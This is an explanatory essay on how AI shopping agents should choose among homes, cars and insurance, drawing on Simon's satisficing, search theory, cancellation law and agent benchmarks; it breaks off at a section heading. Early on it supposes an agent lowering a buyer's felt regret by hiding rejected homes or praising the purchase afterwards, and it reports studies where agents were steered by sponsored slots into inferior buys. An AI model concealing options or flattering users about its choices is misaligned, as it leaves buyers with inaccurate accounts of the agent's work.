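# Should AI agents optimize or satisfice when they make irreversible, high-stakes purchases?

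## What does it mean for an agent to optimize, satisfice or limit regret?

An AI buying agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches for goods or services on a person's behalf, compares them and sometimes pays for them. The user is the person it buys for, who also has to live with the result. An agent can optimize, which means looking for the option with the highest expected value by its own estimate and choosing it. It can satisfice, which means setting a standard, called the aspiration level, and taking an option that meets it without looking for the best. Or it can try to limit regret, a phrase with two meanings that people often confuse. The choice of aim can matter a good deal for a home, a car or an insurance policy, where a mistake is expensive and hard to undo, though it hardly matters for a pair of socks.

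Suppose a buyer gives an agent a budget of $450,000 and wants a home with three bedrooms, a garden and a commute under forty minutes. About 400 homes are for sale in the area.

An agent told to "find the best" evaluates as many of the 400 listings as it can, estimates how good each would be for the buyer, and returns the top one. Suppose that is listing 212, an old house by the river. An agent told to "find one that will do" starts at the top of the list, stops at listing 14, a row house that meets every wish, and never opens listing 212. "Make sure I am not sorry" is harder to follow because it could mean several things. The buyer may want to avoid any house that could turn out badly, or may dread hearing next spring about a better one. The agent could respond by dropping the river house, whose foundations nobody has checked, by arranging an inspection, or by not telling the buyer about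 the homes it rejected. Withholding that information might well spare the buyer some regret, but it would not improve the purchase.

### Utility and expected utility

Choosing the best option requires a measure of how good each outcome is for the person concerned. Economists use a number called utility. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) starts from the textbook model of a shopper, in which the consumer picks the option with the highest utility among those the budget allows. That model is enough when the buyer knows what each option will be like, but nobody fully knows that about a house before buying it.

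Suppose the river house would rate 90 out of 100 if its foundations are sound and 20 if they are not. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, and the probabilities of all the ways things could go add up to 1. Say the agent puts sound foundations at 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for bad ones. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

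0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76

The row house is newer, has a clean inspection report and rates 74 regardless of what happens by the river. An agent that optimizes buys the river house because it rates two points higher.

An optimizing agent needs estimates of utility and probability, and its caution depends on them. Optimizing can sound reckless for a purchase that a person makes once or twice in a lifetime, because the buyer gets the 90 or the 20, not the average of 76. That criticism is only partly fair, since the utilities should already reflect how much the user would mind a bad result. If cracked foundations would ruin this buyer, that outcome should perhaps be rated 5 instead of 20, which lowers the river house to 73 and makes the row house the better choice. A small change in the odds has the same effect. With a 23 percent chance of bad foundations instead of 20, the original utilities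 give the river house 73.9.

### Simon's case for "good enough"

The "economic man" of standard theory has ample knowledge of his situation and a stable order of preferences, and can calculate which action ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon suspected that real people do not fit this description, and he saw no evidence that anybody performs these calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted an account of rational behavior that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

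Simon's example is a person selling a house. The seller decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price, counts anything above it as satisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon calls this threshold the "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but one reason Simon gives for treating both as satisfactory is that offers often arrive one at a time. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and so never gets to choose between the two prices. The aspiration level can also change, rising when satisfactory offers come easily and falling when they do not.

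Simon's model also allows several aspiration levels at once, which a buyer's agent would need. A person comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige has no common unit for the three, but doesn't need one under Simon's rule, because a job is satisfactory if it meets a separate minimum for each. A list of must-haves for a home works the same way.

Simon's rule also requires *every* possible outcome of a risky option to be satisfactory, which is much stricter than "good enough" sounds. If the aspiration level is 70, the row house passes, but the river house fails because one of its possible outcomes is worth only 20. An agent that compared the level with expected utility would accept the river house, whose expected utility is 76. An instruction to "satisfice" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether the average outcome or the worst one must meet the standard.

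The 1955 article refers only to "satisfactory" alternatives, and the verb "satisfice" appears in a 1956 follow-up. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), gives the plainest definition. It describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration "as to how good an alternative he should find", then stops searching and chooses as soon as an alternative meets it. The standard need not be low. A satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 95 would search longer than many optimizers and might never buy a house.

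### Which of Simon's limits an agent still has

Simon's reasons for all this were limited knowledge and limited computing power, which he applied to machines as well as people. In the lecture he refers to "the limited computational powers of men and computers". Nearly fifty years later, the limit on computing has mostly gone, at least for shopping. Bartholomew (2026) is wary of automated buying in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, but grants that agents can scan products in seconds, sift thousands of reviews and read the terms of service. An agent doesn't need to stop at listing 14 to avoid reading the other 386. If the effort of searching were the only reason to satisfice, the case for a satisficing agent would be weak.

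In the lecture, Simon describes the classical model as requiring the decision maker to know all the alternatives, the consequences of each, and how they value those consequences now and will value them later. An agent has incomplete knowledge of all three.

An agent cannot see the home that comes on the market next month, and some businesses keep agents from seeing what is already for sale. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Amazon moved to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its platforms. An agent also cannot determine the state of a foundation from photographs, so somebody has to inspect it in person. Nor can it observe the user's preferences directly. Reusens and colleagues point out that a language model infers them from the prompt, the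 earlier conversation, past behavior and any demographic details it has. The user may not know these preferences either. Simon wrote that a choosing organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", and a buyer may not know how they feel about a forty-minute commute until they have tried it.

Reusens and colleagues also list defects in the models themselves, such as inconsistent answers and choices that change with the wording of the prompt. These defects are probably shrinking, since much of the evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and one study they cite found steadier preferences in larger and newer models. Missing facts about the house and the user are a different kind of limit, because a better model may generate better questions, but somebody still has to answer them.

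In the lecture, Simon says that when a problem is too hard to solve exactly, a decision maker can find either the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general. An agent that rates 400 homes and returns the one with the highest score has found the best home by its own criteria. Whether it is also the best home for the buyer depends on what those criteria leave out, which the agent can't discover by doing more computation with the same criteria.

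### Two meanings of regret

Felt regret is the emotion people have when they think another choice would have turned out better. Calculated regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. When Simon mentions "minimaxing" regret in the 1955 article, he means calculated regret.

If the foundations by the river turn out bad, the buyer of the river house has 20 but could have had 74, a calculated regret of 54. If they turn out sound, the buyer of the row house has 74 but could have had 90, a calculated regret of 16. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible calculated regret is smallest, so it favors the row house.

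That calculation doesn't include feelings, so calculated regret can easily differ from felt regret. A buyer who takes the row house and never hears of the river house again has a calculated regret of 16 but feels no regret. If an earthquake ruins every house in town, an owner may bitterly regret buying theirs, but the calculated regret is zero because no other house on the list would have done better.

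An agent built to lower felt regret could succeed by hiding the homes it rejected or praising the purchase afterwards, without changing the calculated regret. An agent built to keep calculated regret small might choose a sensible house but leave the user feeling worse by including an honest list of near misses. Findings about how people feel after they choose therefore don't support the minimax regret rule, and a proof that the rule has attractive properties doesn't show how users will feel.

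### What agents may buy in December 2026

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI began offering them worldwide on its $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2, 2026. In the US, a Dot can also check out at an online store through a payment service called ChatGPT Wallet. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the store sees the real card number.

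Every purchase needs that approval. The agent shops, and the user commits to the purchase, which makes it binding. This practice predates Dots. According to AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, ChatGPT's 2025 agent also asked permission before buying, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. The agent's aim still matters, because a user who approves one of three homes shortlisted from 400 has not seen the other 397.

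OpenAI plans to go further. In a statement that Steele quotes, the company says it expects users in time to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, category or period. Such limits restrict what an agent may buy, but they don't settle whether it should look for the best item under the cap or take the first decent one.

For a home, these products search and advise, but the buyer signs. A Dot with a budget and a list of must-haves checks apartment listings and reports the matches. This is close to Simon's rule with several aspiration levels, except that the Dot does not choose. Zillow has had an app inside ChatGPT since October 2025, and Realtor.com followed in 2026, according to *Home Search Moved Into ChatGPT* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Realtor.com also has its own assistant, RealAssist, which *Realtor.com Launches RealAssist Conversational Home-Search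 Experience* (Brown, 2026) describes as a guide from the first search through closing. Zillow's guided hub for buyers adds a verified pre-approval, according to *Zillow rolls out personalized homebuying hub* (Han, 2026).

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) bar many things from ChatGPT's shopping listings, from prescription drugs to timeshares, but do not name cars, insurance policies or homes. The obstacle to buying a car or a policy through an agent is more how these purchases are made. Wallet charges a card at a website's checkout, which might cover a deposit on a car or a first premium where the seller accepts it, but not a loan agreement, a transfer of title, or the answers about health and driving that an insurer relies on. With Dots, then, the agent compares options and prepares the purchase, and the user commits to it. Even the bargaining in OpenAI's own examples is modest. In *Bringing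 dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Most people would not want an agent to go further than this. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, the UK and Canada were uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. The few who would accept it mainly had routine or cheap items in mind. Support for using AI in home buying is more mixed. *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (Han, 2026) reports surveys in which 53 percent said they would buy with no human involvement, but only 25 percent felt very comfortable closing on their own.

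## How hard is each purchase to undo, and when is it worth waiting?

Owners can resell a house, trade in a car or cancel an insurance policy, so these purchases are not strictly irreversible. Purchases differ in how much money and time the user loses by undoing them, and in how quickly that loss grows. This loss is separate from how people feel about choices they cannot change. An agent can estimate it in advance, and the estimate can change which recommendation is right.

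### Homes and cars

A home purchase in the United States gets harder to back out of in stages. Until buyers sign a contract, they can walk away and lose only what they spent on looking. After signing, many have contingencies, which are clauses that let them withdraw and recover their deposit if, for example, an inspection finds serious faults or the bank refuses the loan. Deposits commonly run from 1 to 3 percent of the price, or $4,500 to $13,500 on the earlier $450,000 budget. A buyer who backs out after the contingencies expire usually loses the deposit.

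After closing, a buyer can undo the purchase only by selling the home. The buyer typically pays 2 to 5 percent of the price in closing costs, and agents' commissions commonly take another 5 to 6 percent at resale. For this home, the total is between $31,500 and $49,500, before moving costs and any change in the market.

The estimate assumes that the next buyer pays the same price. That is reasonable if the user dislikes the commute, since another buyer may not mind it. If the foundations are faulty, the price falls, because the fault stays with the house and most states require sellers to disclose defects they know about. An agent therefore needs one estimate for a home that doesn't suit the user and a much higher one for a home with a defect.

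The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets people cancel only some sales, mainly those made at the buyer's home or at a seller's temporary location, though many buyers believe they can cancel any purchase within three days. The rule doesn't cover real estate, insurance, deals at a seller's permanent place of business, or vehicles that a dealer with a permanent site sells elsewhere. It also excludes purchases made entirely online, which is how an agent is most likely to buy. A separate federal right to cancel certain loans secured on a home doesn't cover the mortgage used to buy it.

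Much of the loss on a car comes early. A common rule of thumb is that a new car loses about a fifth of its value in the first year, or $8,000 on a $40,000 car. Some of that loss happens on the first day, because a dealer pays less for a car than it charges for the same one. Lemon laws help buyers of some new cars that the maker cannot fix, but most states give buyers no right to return a car just because they are disappointed with it.

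California is now an exception for used cars, giving buyers three days to return one. *Senator Allen Delivers Needed Transparency and Consumer Protections for Car Shoppers*, from the office of the state senator behind the law, gives October 1, 2026 as the starting date. The right covers sales under $50,000 if the car is in good shape and has been driven no more than 400 miles since the sale, according to SlashGear's *This New California Law Changes Everything*. The dealer can charge a restocking fee of 1.5 percent, which is $450 on a $30,000 car. The three days start the day after signing, and the buyer has to return the car in person, according to SlashGear's *California Signed The CARS Act To Further Protect Car Buyers*. Buyers in other states have no similar federal right. CarPro's *California CARS Act Coming Soon* notes that the FTC's rule against dealer scams never took effect and didn't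 include such a right anyway.

An agent can't drive the car back, but it can book a mechanic for the second day. Once the return period ends, the cost of undoing the purchase rises from $450 to probably several thousand dollars. Letting the right to return the car lapse commits the user as much as signing did, so the agent has to track the deadline, just as it has to notice a "final sale" label before it pays.

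### Insurance

Insurance policies are much easier to leave. US states generally give the buyer of a life insurance policy a free-look period, usually at least ten days, to return it for a full refund. Medigap, the private insurance that fills gaps in Medicare, has a thirty-day free look. Policyholders can generally cancel car or home insurance at any time and get the unused premium back, sometimes less a fee. If a user pays $1,800 for a year of home insurance and cancels after two months, a fee of 10 percent of the unused premium would be $150.

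If the house burns down while no policy is in force, however, a policy bought later won't cover the loss. Delaying life insurance poses a similar but slower risk. A person who develops heart disease while an agent compares policies may face a much higher price or find that nobody will insure them.

Cancellation rights also help only with faults that somebody notices in time. A policy that costs $200 a year too much is easy to replace next month, but the user may not discover that a policy excludes floods until after a flood. Mistakes in the application can also go unnoticed. A US life insurer can usually contest a policy during its first two years if the applicant misstated something important, and it tends to look closely when somebody makes a claim. The user's family may therefore be the first to discover that the agent gave a wrong answer about the user's health. The agent should probably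 use the free-look period to check the exclusions and the application, and put less effort into finding a slightly cheaper insurer.

### When the agent buys by mistake

An agent may also buy something the user never wanted. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The legal question would be much the same if an agent signed for the wrong house.

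In the US, a contract made by an AI agent probably binds its user. The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 49 states have adopted, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act treats a program as its user's tool, and two programs can form a contract even if no person looked at what they did. An electronic signature also satisfies a law that requires a signature, so the rule that a sale of land needs a signed document offers little protection by itself.

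The Act has a narrow provision for errors. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's automated system can cancel the result if that system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They have to give prompt notice, return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. No contract can take this right away. The typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site with no confirmation page.

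The Future of Privacy Forum reads this provision as a way to undo purchases made by agents. But the Act's official commentary limits it to errors by individuals and leaves software errors to other rules, chiefly the general law of mistake. The provision therefore doesn't help a user whose own agent chose the wrong house.

The law of mistake also offers limited relief. When only one side is mistaken, US courts generally release that side only if the other knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Any seller would notice the error if an agent offered $4.5 million for a $450,000 home, but would have no reason to suspect one if it offered $450,000 for a home with a terrible commute. Most mistakes about whether a purchase suits the buyer are similarly hard for the seller to notice, so the law helps least with the mistakes that an otherwise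 competent agent is most likely to make.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law takes a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a state enacts it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising result alone does not change that. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This exception would again cover the $4.5 million offer but not the commute. In Britain, the competition regulator's guidance raises no concern about the validity of contracts that an AI agent makes for a consumer, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*.

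It is less settled whether the user can recover the money from somebody else. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent who spends $150 on a $100 errand may owe the principal the other $50, but software has no money and courts cannot penalize it. The company that runs the agent is the obvious party to pay instead. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Providers often disclaim responsibility in their terms, though the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that makes the user responsible for everything.

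A purchase can also be hard to undo because the buyer lacks proof. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that read everything a booking page showed and still could not tell whether a stay fitted the budget. If the agent books and the charge is too high, the only record of the terms shown is the agent's own. The arbitration body AAA-ICDR, in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, expects courts to rely on doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. Disputing the card charge may be enough for a carton of eggs, but an agent buying a home should give almost no weight to the chance of a legal remedy.

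### What it is worth to wait

When a purchase is expensive to undo, it can be worth learning more before buying. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and much of the theory began with nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. The planner can postpone development but cannot reverse it. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the planner expects to learn more, the estimated benefit of developing now should be reduced, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

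Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, and treat those averages as certain, take the irreversible step too often. An agent that gives each home a single expected score and buys the one with the highest score can easily make this mistake. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the idea to business. A firm that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building. It should therefore build only if the factory is worth more than it costs by at least the value of that option.

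Suppose that a home will turn out to be worth $60,000 more to the user than it costs, with probability 0.7, or $90,000 less, with probability 0.3. In thousands of dollars, buying now is worth

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 90 = 15

An agent that compares only buying and not buying would buy. But the user could also order an inspection, which costs 2 and reveals which kind of home it is. It takes a week, and there is a 20 percent risk that somebody else buys the home in the meantime. The user then buys only if the home is still there and the report is good:

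0.8 × 0.7 × 60 − 2 = 31.6

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as buying now. It costs the user 10.4, made up of the fee and a fifth of the expected gain of 42. In return it removes the bad purchase, which had an expected cost of 27. Now suppose that the user could undo a bad purchase for 10 instead of being stuck with the loss of 90:

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39

Buying now is the better choice here, though the home and the odds are the same as before. Buying now and waiting break even when undoing the purchase costs about 35. The estimate for a $450,000 home was between 31.5 and 49.5, so the choice is fairly close if the worst that can happen is a commute the user comes to hate. It isn't close if the risk is bad foundations, because selling the house doesn't get rid of the loss.

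Waiting helps only if the user will learn something. A week's delay with a useless inspection is worth 0.8 × 15 − 2 = 10, less than buying at once. But the inspection doesn't have to be very good. If it misses one in five bad homes and never rejects a good one, waiting is still worth 27.3. Buying now is better only if the inspection misses more than about three-quarters of the bad homes.

An offer contingent on the inspection can do better than either course. If the seller accepts it, nobody else can buy the home during that week, and the user's position is worth 42 − 2 = 40. Sellers with several bidders may refuse such an offer. If a refusal means losing the home, making the offer is better than waiting as long as the chance of acceptance is above 79 percent. An agent that only ranks homes will never find this option, because it is a contract term rather than a feature of a home.

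These calculations assume no risk aversion. They show what an optimizing agent should do when it can gather more information before buying. Under Simon's strict rule, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, the agent would also get an inspection here, because a loss of 90 would almost certainly be unsatisfactory. But the rule ignores the cost of the inspection and the chance that the home will sell in the meantime, so an agent that applied it mechanically would wait even when waiting had a lower expected value than deciding now.

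### When delay cannot be undone

Waiting can also be irreversible. In the example, the user could permanently lose the home to another bidder. If that risk were 70 percent instead of 20, waiting would be worth only 10.6, and the agent should recommend buying now. Buying now becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 60 percent. These figures assume that losing the home returns the user to zero. Losing it matters less if other good homes are likely to come up, and a stopping rule for search has to include that likelihood.

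With insurance, the agent can often recommend buying now and keep looking for a better deal. Suppose the user's home policy expires tonight and the agent expects two more weeks of comparison to save $200. It would do better to recommend renewing tonight, keep looking, and cancel if it finds the cheaper policy than to let the current one lapse. Canceling might cost $50 of the $200 saved, but the user would never spend a night without cover. After a lapse, a mortgage lender may also buy a policy itself and bill the borrower, and car insurers often charge more after a gap. When the user switches, the new policy has to be in force before the old one ends.

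Most Americans have one six-month window to buy Medigap regardless of their health. It starts once they are at least 65 and enrolled in Medicare's medical insurance. After that, insurers in most states can refuse applicants who are ill. An agent that is still comparing plans when the window closes would leave the user worse off than if it had bought almost any of them. A user who buys a mediocre plan in the fifth month can return it within thirty days.

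## How long should the agent search, and do current agents search enough?

An agent that has found a decent home can recommend it or keep looking. Economists have studied this choice since the 1960s. They concluded that when each look takes time or money, a buyer who wants the best result overall should set a standard and take the first option that meets it. This removes part of the conflict between optimizing and satisficing.

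### The gain from one more look

The theory of how long to search began with prices. George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) listed what 27 Chicago dealers asked for the same Chevrolet in February 1959. The prices ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $42. If prices with that spread follow a bell curve, visiting a second dealer lowers the best price a buyer can expect by about $24. A third visit lowers it by another $12, and a tenth by only about $2. Stigler concluded that buyers should keep searching until the expected saving from another visit no longer exceeds its cost.

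Stigler's buyer works out the number of visits in advance. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, considered a job seeker who gets one offer at a time, pays a fixed cost for each, and decides after each one whether to keep searching. The best policy is to accept the first offer above the reservation value, the value at which the expected gain from seeing one more offer equals the cost of getting it.

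Suppose that homes are worth anything from 0 to 100 points to the user, with every value equally likely, and that each look costs c points. If the best home so far is worth R, the next one beats it with probability (100 − R)/100. When it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, (100 − R)/2. The expected gain is the product of the two:

(100 − R)² / 200 = c

If each look costs 2, (100 − R)² is 400 and R is 80. One home in five is worth more than 80, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 10. The chosen home is worth 90 on average, which leaves the user with 80. This equals R because, as McCall showed, the reservation value is also the expected value of the whole search.

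If a look costs only 0.02 points, R rises to 98 and the search takes about 50 looks. They cost 1 point in total, and the user ends up with 98 after that cost. The table gives the expected result after search costs for four standards.

| Standard | Average number of looks | Result if a look costs 2 | Result if a look costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 71 | 75.0 |
| 80 | 5 | 80 | 89.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 75 | 94.8 |
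| 98 | 50 | −1 | 98.0 |

An agent that follows this rule is satisficing, but no other rule would do better at the same search cost. Satisficing is therefore optimal search when the standard is right, though setting that standard is difficult. A person who gives up a Saturday for each viewing may reasonably settle for 80, but an agent that can read listings at almost no cost loses 8 points by copying that standard. Holding out for 98 when each look costs 2 is a worse mistake, because the search uses up everything the home is worth.

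### Which home to look at first

Homes usually differ in ways the agent knows about before it looks closely. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora choosing among closed boxes, each with its own odds and opening fee. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best prize. Weitzman proved that each box has a reservation value that depends only on that box. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once her best prize so far beats the reservation value of every closed box.

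The river house from the earlier example is worth 90 with probability 0.8 and 20 if the foundations are bad, while the row house is worth a certain 74. Suppose an inspection costs 2 points. The reservation value of the river house solves

0.8 × (90 − R) = 2

so R is 87.5. That is more than 74, and the agent should order the inspection. The user then buys the river house if it is sound and the row house if it isn't, which is worth

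0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 74 − 2 = 84.8

Buying the river house without an inspection was worth 76 points. An agent that only compares the two homes as they stand would miss almost nine points.

The reservation value stays at 87.5 even if the agent rates bad foundations 5 instead of 20 because they would ruin the user. Weitzman found that, in general, how bad an option's worst outcomes are doesn't affect which option to inspect first, because a buyer who inspects before buying can walk away. A bigger chance of an excellent outcome raises the reservation value. An agent can therefore inspect risky homes even for a user who is very cautious about which one to buy.

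### What still costs money and time

An agent can read a listing with almost no effort. If each listing read deducts a ten-thousandth of a point, the formula gives a search of about 700 listings. Only 400 homes are for sale, so the agent should read all of them, though the more estimates it compares, the more likely the highest one is to be an overestimate.

Some questions also take less effort to ask now. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the example of a roof's age. Checking it used to take a phone call, but an agent can ask every seller.

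Other steps in the search still burden the user. A viewing takes half a day, and an inspection costs several hundred dollars and covers only one house. A loan application usually leads to a credit check, which can lower the user's score a little. US scoring models generally count several mortgage checks within a few weeks as one, so the agent should send those applications together. A life insurer may want a medical exam. Weitzman also counts what the buyer loses by waiting, such as another month's rent or a month without a car.

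The agent should therefore decide at each stage whether one more check is worth the time and money, rather than apply one standard to the whole search. It might read all 400 listings, question forty sellers, arrange five viewings and pay for one or two inspections.

When offers expire, the agent should also lower its standard as fewer viewings remain. Suppose the user's lease is ending, there is time for five viewings at no cost, and each seller wants an answer before the next viewing. The user has to take the fifth home if they get that far, and it is worth 50 on average, so they should accept anything above 50 at the fourth viewing. The same reasoning, worked backward, gives standards of 62.5 at the third viewing, about 70 at the second and about 74 at the first. An agent that insisted on 80 throughout would leave the user with no home about a third of the time.

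### When the agent cannot calculate the standard

All these calculations require the agent to know how good the available homes are likely to be. Simon's satisficer needs only a standard, which is an advantage when nobody has that information. Stigler conceded that a buyer who enters a completely new market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so can't know how much searching is rational.

McCall showed that searchers who overestimate their prospects search too long and those who underestimate them stop too soon. One mistake can hurt the user much more than the other. Suppose each look costs 2 and the agent assumes that values run up to 100, but nothing the user can afford is worth more than 85. The agent sets its standard at 80, which only one home in 17 meets, and the user ends up with 48.5 after search costs. The right standard, about 67, would have left the user with 67. If the agent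 instead assumes a ceiling of 85 when the true one is 100, it sets its standard at 67 and the user ends up with 77 instead of 80. When looks are expensive and the market is unfamiliar, setting the standard too low is the safer mistake, which supports Simon's case for satisficing.

An agent can also learn about the options as it searches. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) analyzes a searcher who doesn't know which of two distributions the options come from. Evidence for the worse distribution lowers the stopping point or leaves it unchanged, and evidence for the better one raises it or leaves it unchanged. Simon's aspiration level moves in the same directions, so an observer may find it hard to distinguish a learning optimizer from a satisficer that adjusts its aspiration level.

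Simon's objection probably applies to only part of an agent's work. An agent can read every asking price in town and the records of recent sales, so it can estimate the spread of prices far better than a buyer in 1955 could. It knows much less about hidden defects or how the user will feel when they walk in, so although it can calculate a standard for judging listings, it will have to guess part of its standard for viewings.

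### Agents that take the first offer

In tests, agents often stop searching much earlier than is justified when further search takes little effort. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. Each customer's agent had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and they almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 percent in some conditions.

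Taking the first proposal does no harm if the others are no better, but another experiment suggests that these agents searched badly. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, which can't hurt a good searcher because it can ignore the extra options. Yet the total value customers received, minus what they paid, fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

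Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad proposal first and accept it. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Those two models could choose well from a good shortlist, so most of the loss came from how they made their own shortlists.

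### CAVEAT: the same shop with and without steering

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer ones in nine imitation marketplaces, including a general store, a lodging site and a grocery service. Each request combined requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as the lightest one. Exactly one product met all the requirements and was the best on every preference, so the researchers could check whether the agent had bought the right thing.

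Agents did each task in a neutral shop and again in one that used eight common sales techniques. These were sponsored slots and higher rankings for some products, a base price shown before the full price, discount labels, preselected extras, low-stock messages, badges and extra steps. Both shops had the same products and facts, and none of the techniques involved a false statement.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in the neutral shop and 17.3 percent of the time in the one that promoted certain products. The strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort, fell from 91 to 54 percent. Most of the failures benefited the shop. Agents bought one of the promoted products in 63 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for the same products without promotion.

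Li and colleagues also tested each technique separately in the general store, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score without steering. Sponsored slots cut its score to 63 percent, favorable ranking to 75 percent and delayed prices to 83 percent. Messages about low stock or popularity, which put pressure on human shoppers, lowered it by less than 2 points.

In the large catalog, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol, now on high reasoning effort, found the best product in 90 percent of neutral runs. With steering, it failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on page 1, having seen about 1 percent of the catalog, and bought an inferior product that met the requirements. The effort of turning pages can't explain this, because the best product wasn't on page 1 of the neutral shop either, yet the same model usually found it. The sorting and filtering tools still worked with steering.

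### Why the agents failed

Li and colleagues read 200 runs, identified three weaknesses, and tested each with an experiment. One weakness, which they call "premature search closure", is stopping after a few acceptable products. To test it, they moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The move did more than get the product noticed, since agents had already seen it and turned it down in most of the earlier runs.

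"Objective drift" means the agent adopts a priority the user never stated. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences and changed only their order in the request. In 86 of 100 runs, it bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the preference mentioned first. A user who asks for "a garden and a short commute" might therefore get a different house from one who asks for "a short commute and a garden".

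The remaining weakness is buying before the important facts are clear. In one test, the search results showed only the price of a product's basic version, and the price of the version the user wanted appeared on the product's own page. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one whose full price was missing from the search results. An agent buying a home would make a similar mistake if it compared asking prices and overlooked homeowners' association fees.

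Li and colleagues built software to correct these habits. Before browsing, the agent writes a fixed list of the requirements and preferences. Before buying, it can call a checking tool that requires it to show evidence that it has covered the available options and that no missing fact could change the choice. This software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the steered large catalog from 0 to 80 percent. Putting much the same advice in the prompt raised it only to 13 percent, even though the agent then worked almost as long. The score was 67 percent with only the checking tool and 7 percent with only the list, so most of the improvement came from making the agent justify its decision to stop.

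CAVEAT is a stress test, so its 17.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in real shops. The favored products never included the best one, whereas a real platform sometimes promotes what the user wants. Newer models also do better. In the steered general store at low effort, GPT-5 never found the best product, GPT-5.5 found it 12 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52 percent. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol found it 90 percent of the time. CAVEAT doesn't cover the successors to that model, which dates from July 2026, but they would probably score higher still. However, the score of zero on the large catalog also came at high effort, so better reasoning alone may not be enough when there are thousands of listings.

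### Position matters even when the agent sees everything

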